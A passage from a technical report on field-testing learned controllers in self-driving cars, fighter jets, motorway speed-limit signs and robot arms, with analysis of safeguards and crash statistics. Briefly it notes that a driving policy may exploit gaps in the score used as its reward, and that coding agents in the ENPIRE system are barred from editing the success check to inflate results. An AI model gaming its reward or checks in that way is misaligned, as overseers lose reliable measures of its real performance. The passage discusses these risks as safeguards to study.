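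1. It estimates the distance and speed of another vehicle from the vehicle's apparent size, and misses changes too small for a person to see.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, giving more weight to lawful ones.
3. It accumulates "surprise" as its current plan looks less and less suitable.
4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best it can find. It needs another 0.2 seconds to move its foot from one pedal to the other.

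In one simulation at 15 m/s, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead, the model took 0.6 seconds to detect that vehicle's braking, 0.6 seconds to decide and 0.2 seconds to reach the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for "reference driver", and uses it to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. An older Waymo model, NIEON, mainly represented when a person would react, whereas ReD also represents the choice between braking and swerving. The indicator compares how often the automated vehicle and the reference driver each crash in the same simulated conflicts. It can reveal poor collision avoidance before there are enough real crashes to count. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) reports that Arkady Zgonnikov, one of the model's authors, expects it to allow clear and measurable requirements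 for manufacturers.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a braking vehicle ahead and an oncoming vehicle that crosses into the lane, then tested it unchanged on a third, a car that turns into the driver's path at an intersection. The model's median reaction times in the third conflict were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model generalizes beyond the data used to tune it, although the comparison had only 26 human responses for each version of the conflict.

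The reference driver is a model that imitates people, including their failures. In the version of the oncoming conflict where the other vehicle headed straight for the driver, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3 per cent of simulations. When it compared ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6 per cent. An automated vehicle that crashed in 65 per cent of these conflicts would therefore do better than the published reference driver but worse than the version that compares more plans. Waymo describes the reference driver as careful and competent, but how demanding the benchmark is depends on settings such as the number of plans compared. An independent body should choose these settings, or at least publish results for several.

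The model also assumes that the other vehicle does not react to the driver, and it omits the effects of rain, snow, fog and darkness on visibility. Its validation covers conflicts with one other vehicle. It therefore provides no tested benchmark for a driver on an icy road. Waymo has released research code for non-commercial use, so other teams can test these limits.

### Blocked ambulances

A driverless car may cause serious harm without hitting anything, for example by stopping in front of an ambulance. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency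 scenes are rare "edge cases".

Crash rates do not count these events. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, the patient harmed by the delay may be miles away and will not appear in any crash report. The letter describes multiple instances without giving a number or naming a company. It shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether human drivers do better.

To measure obstruction of emergency responders, operators would have to count encounters with emergency scenes and record how many caused an obstruction and for how long. Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure because a fleet can cover many miles without encountering an emergency scene. These records would also reveal a conflict between indicators, since stopping when a vehicle cannot interpret its surroundings is a common fallback that tends to improve collision figures but may block an ambulance.

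NHTSA has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that the standards should require manufacturers to demonstrate how a vehicle responds when a police officer overrides a traffic signal or when its confidence drops. Such demonstrations would usefully supplement crash statistics, since a regulator can stage these situations many times without waiting for them to occur.

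### What the companies state about reinforcement learning

Waymo and Tesla both state that they use reinforcement learning, but neither attributes a measured reduction in crashes to it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists feedback signals for reinforcement learning during training and for evaluation by the "Critic", a program that looks for bad driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the vehicle make such training possible. It also mentions reinforcement learning as one of the techniques in a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer is a form of runtime assurance, although it is itself partly learned.

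Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes from June 2026, mentions an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage in training Tesla's driving network and claims improvements in a wide variety of scenarios. A human driver must supervise the software and stay ready to take over, so any crash rate would reflect the driver as well as the network.

The IIHS result is for Waymo's whole service, including its laser scanners, radar, detailed maps, choice of roads and remote assistance. The crash data end in December 2024, a year before the first of these statements, so the statements don't establish how Waymo had trained the policies that drove those miles. To measure how much reinforcement learning contributed, Waymo would have to compare two versions of the system under the same conditions, differing only in that part of the training.

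Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving system risks "grading its own homework". The same risk arises if the Critic's score is also the reward, because the policy may exploit gaps in the score, as in the example of the vehicle close behind the lorry. At least one indicator in a field test should therefore not be used in training.

### A minimum set for a field report

The table shows what a short report on the second week of the delivery robot's trial could contain. The additional figures are invented, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

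| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | policy version 12, weights frozen; takeover threshold 0.7 m (previous week: 1.0 m) |
| Exposure | 100 hours, 200 km |
| Conditions met | dry floors for 92 hours, wet floors for 8 hours; no ice, no outdoor use |
| Harm | no collisions: at most 0.03 per hour overall, at most 0.37 per hour on wet floors |
| Violations | none of the 0.4 m distance limit |
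| Margin | smallest distance 0.5 m; 0.40 approaches per hour to within 1 m (0.29–0.55) |
| Interventions | 0.20 takeovers per hour (0.13–0.31) |
| Strain | hottest motor at 71 °C, rated limit 90 °C |
| Warning signs | 14 alarms for high prediction error, 11 of them on wet floors |
| Recovery | stayed upright after 9 of 10 test pushes of equal strength (55–99.7%) |
| Effects on others | blocked a doorway twice, for 3 minutes in total |
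| Indicators used in training | jerk, distance to people |

The entries for wet floors deserve the most attention. They account for 8 per cent of the hours but 79 per cent of the alarms. The robot had no collisions in its eight hours on wet floors, but its average rate there could still be as high as one every 2.7 hours. The company should test the robot for longer on wet floors, at low speed and with the old takeover threshold, before relying on the overall collision figure for those conditions.

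## Field trials and their results

Learned controllers have flown a fighter jet in mock combat, driven cars in rush-hour traffic and set the speed limits on a motorway. All of these trials took place in the United States from 2022 onwards and could have hurt people, so each team put safeguards around its policy. The motorway deployment affected 28 million trips in six months. It ran long enough to produce crash figures, but it is hard to tell how much of the change in crashes the learned policy caused.

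### Dogfights with a safety pilot aboard

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop autonomous air combat that pilots would trust. It chose the dogfight, close combat between two aircraft, as its test problem. The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 took place entirely in simulation, and the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot. The entries ranged from programs with hand-written rules to ones that were entirely learned. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that switched between several specialised policies during a fight.

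In December 2022 the programme moved to the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later made the Guardrails flights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organisations flew different algorithms over several days. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot on board was ready to take control. The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, without giving figures. DARPA had skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more but meant that engineers had to discover these differences on a crewed, full-size jet.

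In 2023 the X-62A flew against real F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, but they never used the safety switch during the dogfights.

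If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft heading straight for each other from 2,000 feet apart would collide in 1.1 seconds. Waymo's reference driver needed 1.4 seconds to respond in one simulation. A fighter pilot may be quicker, but can't wait until the aircraft are that close to find out whether the agent will turn away. The switch therefore gave better protection against slow errors, such as a drift towards the ground, than against a wrong turn just before the aircraft passed each other. This made the gradual progression from defensive to offensive manoeuvres an important safeguard too.

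Nobody needed the switch, which is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Even if all 21 of the programme's test flights had been dogfights, the result would be compatible with pilots needing the switch on up to 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so an early success is weak evidence about the final version. Kohler's article comes from the Air Force wing at Edwards, where the flights took place, and does not give the number of engagements.

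Neither DARPA nor Kohler states how the teams trained the agents that flew. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions that one team took six months to train a "liquid time-constant network", a type of neural network, and fly it. Some of the agents may well have been trained with reinforcement learning, as in the AlphaDogfight contest, but these accounts don't establish it.

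The same paper lists conditions that the X-62A work does not cover, including real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. Real sensors matter most for safety, because a late detection can leave both the agent and its monitor with wrong information. Two further programmes address some of these gaps. AIR plans to study several autonomous aircraft operating with incomplete information, and VENOM plans to use F-16s in their operational configuration as test aircraft.

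### A hundred cars in rush-hour traffic

When a driver on a crowded motorway brakes a little too hard, the next driver brakes harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels backwards through the traffic. A car that keeps a steadier speed and a larger gap can absorb part of the wave. In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a research group, tested this idea for five days with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes this as the largest test of traffic-smoothing vehicles up to 2023.

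The automation controlled only acceleration and braking, so a person had to steer each car. A server supplied target speeds based on traffic further ahead, but its data were about three minutes old and averaged over long stretches of road, so each car had to rely on its own measurements of the vehicle in front to respond to sudden events. Jang and colleagues developed two types of learned controller. One set the acceleration directly, and the other worked through the car's adaptive cruise control, the standard function that keeps a chosen speed and gap.

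In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller of the first type. In simulation, a lead vehicle replayed speeds recorded on I-24. The policy drove the car behind it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed. The reward favoured low fuel consumption and gentle acceleration. When the policy controlled 4 per cent of cars, fuel savings exceeded 15 per cent on recordings with many waves. The smoothing effect was weaker when the simulated drivers could change lanes.

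A failsafe overrides this policy and brakes at 3 m/s² when the time to collision falls to 6 seconds. As a precaution, it overstates the car's own speed v and calculates the closing speed as

1.13v + 1 − speed of the vehicle ahead.

Even a car travelling at the same speed as the car ahead must keep a minimum gap of 14 m at 10 m/s and 30 m at 30 m/s.

These gaps are not always enough. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as dry asphalt allows, at 6.9 m/s², and the failsafe reacts at once. At 10 m/s, the controlled car stops 4.6 m behind the other vehicle. At 30 m/s, it needs 150 m to stop but has only 95.5 m, so they collide after about 3.9 seconds. A car at its minimum gap is safe in this situation only up to about 13 m/s (48 km/h). That is enough for slow-moving queues, but at motorway speed the car also depends on its human driver, any emergency braking system it has, or the policy keeping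 a larger gap than the failsafe requires.

The reported field results concern traffic flow and energy use. Preliminary results from Vanderbilt University (2023) indicated that a single controlled car could influence up to 20 vehicles around it. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third-party summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars.

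*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a hand-designed controller on one of the 100 vehicles during the morning rush hour of 16 November. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic. Over 1.4 km, the variance of speeds behind the car was half the variance in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 m, and the oscillations reappeared about 600 m behind the car. This is a single run, and some waves may fade by themselves, but it shows that smoothing traffic doesn't require a learned policy.

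The controller's safety module calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop if the vehicle ahead brakes fully:

v_safe = √( 2a · (h − s₀ + v_L² / (2a_L)) ).

Here h is the gap, s₀ is a fixed safety distance, v_L is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and a and a_L are the maximum braking rates of the two vehicles. Like the barrier value for two vehicles, the formula compares stopping distances. With the braking rates from the example above, it would require a gap of at least 84.5 m at 30 m/s, almost three times the failsafe's minimum.

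This protection assumes that the error in the measured gap is bounded. Several times during the experiment the front sensor lost its signal, which can happen on hills and curves or when the radar malfunctions. The controller may then greatly overestimate the gap, which breaks this assumption. For example, with a safety distance of 2 m, the formula allows a speed of 11 m/s when the vehicle ahead is 15 m away and travelling at 10 m/s. If the sensor loses that vehicle and the software assumes a gap of 100 m, the formula allows 25 m/s.

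The five-day test was too short to measure a crash rate. If each of the 100 cars had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have covered 50,000 miles. At the human crash rate in the IIHS comparison, that distance would produce an average of 0.2 crashes. Failsafe activations per hour would be a more useful safety indicator for such a short test.

### Speed limits set by a learned policy

A much longer deployment began on the same road on 8 March 2024, when a learned policy started setting the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of I-24, which carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the launch. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assesses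 the first six months, during which the system made 34 million decisions. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* gives first-year totals of 70 million decisions and 55 million trips.

Every 30 seconds, each gantry's controller chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Its inputs are the speed and density of traffic near its own gantry and the next one upstream, and the limit chosen for the next gantry downstream. All the controllers use the same policy and choose in turn, starting from the downstream end, so that limits can fall in steps as traffic approaches a queue. The team trained the policy in a simulation with eight gantries and assumed only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs.

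Four rules constrain the policy's choices:

- A mask removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next gantry downstream, so that drivers do not face a sudden drop.
- A speed-matching rule corrects choices of 30 or 70 mph that are far from the actual traffic speed.
- A cap enforces lower maximum limits on some stretches and during roadworks.
- A smoothing rule removes isolated peaks. For example, it changes 30, 60, 50 to 30, 50, 50.

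The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before it displays them. Before the launch, the team also ran the policy on live traffic data for about two months without letting it control the signs. This let them see which limits it would choose, though not how drivers would respond.

Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98 per cent of the policy's decisions reached the signs without correction. The full results vary considerably:

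| Gantries and time | Posted unchanged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all gantries | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| Eastbound, all gantries | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| Westbound, without special maximum limits | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Eastbound, without special maximum limits | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Same westbound gantries, peak hours | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| Same eastbound gantries, peak hours | 86.5% | 13.5% |

Most corrections on the full set of gantries are harmless. The policy learned with a maximum of 70 mph everywhere, so the cap corrects it whenever traffic flows freely on a stretch with a lower maximum. The peak-hour figures are more important, because the signs are needed most in heavy traffic. In the eastbound peak, the rules corrected more than one decision in eight, over five times the all-day rate. The all-day rate is lower because it includes many quiet hours in which 70 mph is the right choice.

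The table also leaves out one safeguard, the mask, which restricts the policy's options before it chooses. A restricted choice still counts as the policy's own, so the published share does not show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

Not every correction makes the road safer. For example, if traffic is moving at 43 mph, the policy chooses 30 mph and the next gantry shows 40 mph, the speed-matching rule raises the limit to 50 mph. The authorities reasonably want limits that they can easily explain to drivers, but here the override makes the sign less cautious.

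The correction rates were almost the same in the first seven weeks as over the full six months, so there is no sign that the policy's behaviour was drifting. The six months, from March to September, did not include a winter. Zhang and colleagues also measured the mismatch between training and deployment. They drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulations and from peak traffic on ten real days, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between each pair of samples. The simulated samples closely resembled one another. The real days varied more, and the distance between simulation and reality was larger still.

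The low correction rate shows that the policy rarely broke the operating rules on unfamiliar data, but it does not show whether drivers received the right warnings. The team regards the low rate as evidence that the policy is robust to this mismatch.

### Missed warnings, measured by two sets of sensors

Zhang and colleagues looked for places where traffic slowed to below 30 mph before the next gantry. They counted a warning as correct if the last gantry before the slowdown showed 30 mph as a vehicle passed it. A 30 mph limit counted as a false warning if traffic stayed above 40 mph after it. The test covered a camera-monitored stretch of about four miles on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The older rule-based algorithm processed the same data in the background without controlling the signs.

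| Algorithm and its input | Speeds used to judge it | Slowdowns with correct warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, radar | radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned, radar | cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based, radar | cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned, cameras | cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The policy missed 2.0 per cent of slowdowns according to the radar data it uses, but 11.4 per cent according to the cameras. The radar figures are averages over time and across all lanes, so they do not show brief slowdowns that a driver would encounter.

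On the camera data, the learned policy still missed fewer slowdowns than the old rules (11.4 per cent compared with 25.6 per cent), without giving more false warnings. The last row suggests that better sensors would roughly halve the remaining misses.

The policy also responded faster than the rules to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. The team labelled 546 such events by hand. On average, the policy responded in less than a minute and the rules in 2.15 minutes, while reports took more than nine minutes to reach the traffic centre's database. Some staff began to treat unusual limits as a sign of an incident and to check the nearby cameras.

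### Crashes before and after the signs

The signs went live on 20 June 2023, more than eight months before the learned policy took control of them. Zhang and colleagues compared the year after the signs went live with the year before. They separated crashes near a sign showing a reduced limit from crashes near a sign showing its maximum, and used old traffic data to work out what the signs would have shown in the earlier year. Secondary crashes are those that result from an earlier incident, such as when a driver hits the queue behind it.

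| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Maximum limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper's abstract reports a 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate, which seems to be the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. Chance could explain the 14 per cent fall, because the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 29 per cent to a rise of 4 per cent if crashes are independent. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a fall in secondary crashes.

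Neither change is evidence for reinforcement learning in particular, because the learned policy controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of the year. The State of Tennessee (2023) recorded 204 crashes in the first two months after the signs went live, 25 per cent fewer than in the same weeks of 2022, although no learned policy was in use in either period.

A later evaluation, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), used crash data from other motorways around Nashville to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the speed-limit and lane-control signs. There were 14.0 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than predicted, 10.4 per cent fewer minor-injury crashes and 3.8 per cent fewer crashes with only property damage. Adding up the paper's figures for all levels of severity gives a reduction of about 6 per cent. Secondary crashes fell by 13.8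 per cent, far less than the 50 per cent in the earlier study.

Gu and Han also report an 18.1 per cent fall in crashes with suspected serious injuries, but their table is inconsistent. It lists 34 of these crashes after the installation, compared with a prediction of 29.3, which would be an increase of 16 per cent. A count of 24 would match the stated reduction, so the 34 may be a misprint. Fatal crashes rose from six to seven, too few to support any conclusion.

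The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarises the state's final report. Crashes fell by 7 per cent, from an annualised 1,811 to 1,679, while traffic rose by 8 per cent. The summary's title attributes the 14 per cent reduction to the AI-based system, but that figure comes from the year when hand-written rules controlled the signs most of the time. The system is a software platform that went live in September 2023, almost six months before the learned policy, so "AI-based" does not mean that a learned policy chose the limits.

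The signs may also have worsened congestion. Gu and Han found that it started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer than before. Median westbound delay in peak hours rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile, partly because traffic had grown. The state's report found almost no change in average travel times. Gu and Han put the benefits at $1.13 per dollar spent, while the state put them at $4.98.

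The signs have probably reduced crashes modestly. Rule-based signs can do this too. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of variable speed limits in Belgium that found 18 per cent fewer injury crashes and 20 per cent fewer rear-end collisions. The learned policy gives better warnings, which is a good reason to expect some further benefit, but nobody can separate that benefit from the effect of the signs themselves in these crash figures.

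The state could easily test the two algorithms directly by alternating them from day to day, because the road's software can already run both. At about 1,679 crashes a year, about 20 months of this would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference in crashes, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. However, the rules missed more than twice as many slowdowns as the other algorithm, so the state would have to decide whether the result is worth the risk of weaker warnings on half the days.

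### What a quiet safeguard means in each trial

The safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights, while the rules on I-24 corrected between 1.6 and 18.7 per cent of decisions, depending on the gantries and time of day. This difference does not mean that the jet's agents were safer, because a pilot uses the switch only when something seems dangerously wrong, whereas the rules for the signs also correct choices that are merely confusing or above a local maximum.

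The possible harm from one bad decision also differs. A wrong turn in a nose-to-nose pass can kill two pilots within seconds, whereas a wrong speed limit takes effect only through drivers, who can see the traffic ahead and often ignore the sign. Gu and Han found the lowest compliance in the fast lane. Imperfect compliance limits both the benefit of a good policy and the damage from a bad one, which helps to explain why the state could let a learned policy run day and night without a person approving each decision. The deployment is therefore weak evidence that a policy with direct control of brakes could run with as little supervision.

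The teams also differed in how actively they looked for difficult conditions. The dogfight team deliberately moved to harder manoeuvres step by step. The car team sought congestion because it needed traffic to smooth, but it did not plan the sensor failures. The road signs operated in whatever conditions arose, including hundreds of incidents. Tests designed to provoke failure, such as the kicks in the Real-DRL trials or the Guardrails pilots' attempts to break the limits, can reveal a weakness much sooner.

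Few of the trials measured safety directly. The flights recorded the closest distance and the activity of the safety switch, and the car test recorded speeds and energy use. In the laboratory, He and colleagues could let the Jackal robot collide 40 times in 500 runs without hurting anyone, which gave them a usable collision rate. That rate would be unacceptable on a public road, so a responsible trial of cars or aircraft will usually be too short or too safe to measure a collision rate. Trials of the signs avoid this problem because crashes occur in the surrounding traffic whether or not a policy controls the signs.

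The speed limit signs are a promising source of evidence about how the policy performs in bad weather. The policy has operated through at least one winter, and the system logs every speed limit it posts. Researchers could match those logs with weather and crash records to find out whether warnings come early enough on wet or icy roads.

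## Practical difficulties of testing in deployment

Learned controllers are usually harder to test in cars, drones or walking robots than in road signs. The conditions that most need testing are rare, and a failure can wreck the machine or injure the person supervising it. Even a successful test may no longer be valid after the next policy update.

### Floods and smoke

Testers cannot schedule a flash flood. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas. The water swept it into Salado Creek, and recovering it took four days, according to Traffic Technology Today. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

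Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" when they detect water that might be impassable, according to the recall form it filed with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). One car had detected such water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. It would have passed a test of whether it could detect water, because the fault was in its response. The form gives no cause. Stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, and the software may have weighed that risk badly against the risk of driving into the water.

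Two months later an empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, drove into the scene of a fire. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had closed it off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed out under the guidance of a remote operator. Firefighters put out cones only after that. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled 105 vehicles. Neither company's filing explains how it trained its software, so the two cases are evidence about testing automated vehicles in general, not about reinforcement learning in particular.

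Staged tests can differ from such events in important ways. A basin on a test track holds still water of known depth, whereas the water in San Antonio was moving fast enough to carry a car away. A team staging a fire would probably use artificial fog and put cones around it for safety. A policy could pass that test by stopping for the cones without responding to the fog.

Engineers can reduce this problem by staging parts of a hazard separately. They can record sensor data at fire-service training burns to test whether the system detects real smoke, and use a closed track to test whether it stops after detecting smoke. They can leave out the cones in both tests. Conditions they still cannot test belong outside the operating region. Waymo restricted its operating region this way on the day of the flood, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were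 likely to flood. The restriction did not require fixing the software, but it works only for floods that someone can predict, so it would not keep a car away from a burst water main on a dry day.

A permanent remedy is harder to test than a restriction because there are few real examples to test it against. Zoox released new software on 15 July, 25 days after the fire, and its review of past driving had found no similar event. Waymo was still developing its final remedy when it filed the recall in May. NHTSA replied that the company had not supplied a remedy and would have to describe one in an amended report.

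### Runs that no one can repeat

When a policy fails in simulation, an engineer can rerun the program with the same random numbers and see the same failure. On a real machine, the second run always differs. The battery has lost charge and may deliver less peak power to the motors, a joint has worn a little, and the wind has changed. Someone who has met the robot before may also walk around it more confidently.

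*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automates research on robot arms by having AI coding agents write the control software, try it on real robots, study the logs and revise it. One task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target. All three coding agents that the team tested solved it in simulation, but two failed with real robots. According to the team, they failed because friction, robot dynamics and the movement of objects are less predictable in reality and vary between trials and between robots.

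Changes in conditions between runs can make a worse policy look better. If a team tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, any difference may be due to a warmer motor or a dustier floor. The team can address this by switching between the two policies in random order on the same machines and recording battery charge, temperature and surface for each run. It still can't repeat a run exactly, but changes in conditions will affect both policies about equally.

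Variation between machines also reduces what a given number of runs can show. If n runs are divided equally among several robots, with m runs each, and outcomes on the same robot have a correlation of ρ, the runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a team makes ten runs on each of eight robots and ρ is 0.2. The 80 runs are then worth about 29. If all 80 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 10 per cent instead of 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The team would learn more from two runs on each of 40 robots, and 80 runs on a single robot would say little about any other.

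### Damaged hardware and automatic resets

A simulator resets a fallen robot in a millisecond, but a real robot may need a new leg. Even after a harmless failure, a person usually has to put everything back in place. At two minutes per reset, 459 runs would require more than 15 hours of resetting.

ENPIRE automates this work for a fleet of eight stations, each with a two-armed robot. The coding agents first build three safeguards and testing tools for each task, with people checking the results:

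- Hard limits restrict where the arms may go and how they may move. If a robot exceeds a limit, the trial ends at once, counts as a failure and triggers a reset.
- An automatic check decides whether the trial succeeded. For inserting a pin into a 4 mm hole, it combines camera images with the height of the gripper and an estimate of the contact force. For threading a zip tie, it uses two camera views so that a misleading angle does not produce a false success.
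- An automatic reset returns the robot and the objects to the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment just before the pin enters the hole.

Once the tools work, the coding agents can use them but not change them. Otherwise, an agent might raise its score by editing the check instead of improving the policy. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to reach a near-perfect success rate on the pin task from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

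The reported success rates need careful reading if they are to serve as evidence of safety. Xiao and colleagues count a trial as successful if the robot completes the task within eight retries. They argue that recovering from a mistake is part of skill, which is reasonable for pins. But if attempts were independent, a policy that succeeds on only 44 per cent of attempts would succeed at least once in eight attempts in 99 per cent of trials. A drone flying near a wall may crash the first time it fails, so the success rate on first attempts is the relevant measure of its safety.

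A trial that ends because the robot swings its arm past a hard limit scores zero, the same as one in which it drops a pin, so a safety report would have to count limit violations separately. Resets also start the robot at the hardest phase of the task, so the measured failure rate is not the rate in ordinary use. It may be higher because every run includes the difficult part, or lower because no run includes the approach to it.

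The method suits machines that can stop safely at any moment. An arm that freezes at its limit does no harm, but a quadrotor that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops dead may be hit from behind. Teams testing machines that can't stop safely use tethers, nets, padded floors or low speeds, but each of these changes the behaviour under test. For example, a tether meant to catch a robot when it falls may also steady it beforehand.

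### How 0.2 seconds becomes 3 metres

A controller's commands always take effect after a delay. Suppose a vehicle's camera takes 20 images a second, so an obstacle may appear up to 0.05 seconds before the next image. The computer takes another 0.05 seconds to process the image and run the policy, and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond. The total delay can therefore reach 0.2 seconds. At 15 m/s, the vehicle travels 3 m in that time and then needs its usual 16.4 m to stop on dry asphalt.

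If the backup controller doesn't account for the delay and waits until 16.4 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6.4 m/s, just as it would with a distance sensor that reads 3 m too long. The first safety claim for this vehicle allowed for only 0.12 seconds of delay at a grip of 0.3. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 2.7 m/s.

A delay increases stopping distance by a larger proportion at low speed. At 5 m/s the vehicle needs 1.8 m to stop, and a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 1 m, an increase of more than half. At 30 m/s the same delay adds only 9 per cent. Engineers who test small delivery robots close to people therefore have as much reason to measure delays as those who test cars.

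Besides using up distance, delays can cause a policy that is stable in a simulator without delays to shake the hardware apart. In the earlier example, the machine's state x halves at every step because the policy commands −x/2. If each command is based on a reading that is three steps old, the policy keeps pushing after the machine has passed the target. A machine that has been resting at 1 swings to −1.25, then to 1.5, and each swing is larger than the last. At 50 steps a second, three steps are only 0.06 seconds.

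Real delays also vary. The same software runs more slowly on a small processor, as the teacher in Real-DRL did, and any processor may slow down when it is hot or busy. The best remedy is to measure the whole delay on the finished machine with the processor under full load, from a physical event such as a lamp lighting up to the first movement of the brakes. The team can then use the longest observed delay, plus a margin, in the monitor and in every simulated test.

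### Injured and late supervisors

Test drivers sit in automated cars to take over when the software fails, and its driving sometimes injures them. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, records that TechCrunch obtained from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking or swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes 11 of the injuries in 2025 to Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

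False detections were a common cause of hard braking. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that some cars braked for debris that was not there, and that Zoox contractors also described software that shut down and stopped the car abruptly. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. The injury records are incomplete because OSHA requires employers to report only some injuries, and nobody can calculate a rate without the hours driven, but the records show that hard braking is itself a hazard. A monitor with large buffers will prevent more collisions but probably cause more injuries from hard braking, which crash rates do not include.

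A test driver may also react too late, and inattention is only part of the reason. In the 1.4 seconds that Waymo's reference driver took to respond, a car at 15 m/s covers 21 m. Braking takes another 16.4 m, so a driver with that response time must begin to react at least 37.4 m from the obstacle. A good policy can wait until nearly 16.4 m before it brakes. Between those distances, the driver can't tell a competent policy from one that has missed the obstacle. A driver who waits until 30 m to react starts braking with 9 m left and hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. A driver who always reacts by 37.4 m will take over from policies that were about to brake.

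Companies can lower both risks by requiring the policy to start braking early and gently during tests, so that people can see in time that the car is going to stop. They can also find many false detections, such as a shadow that would have triggered a hard stop, without risking neck injuries. To do this, they have a person drive while the software, which does not yet control the brakes, processes the same sensor data and records when it would have braked.

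### Failures that a safeguard hides

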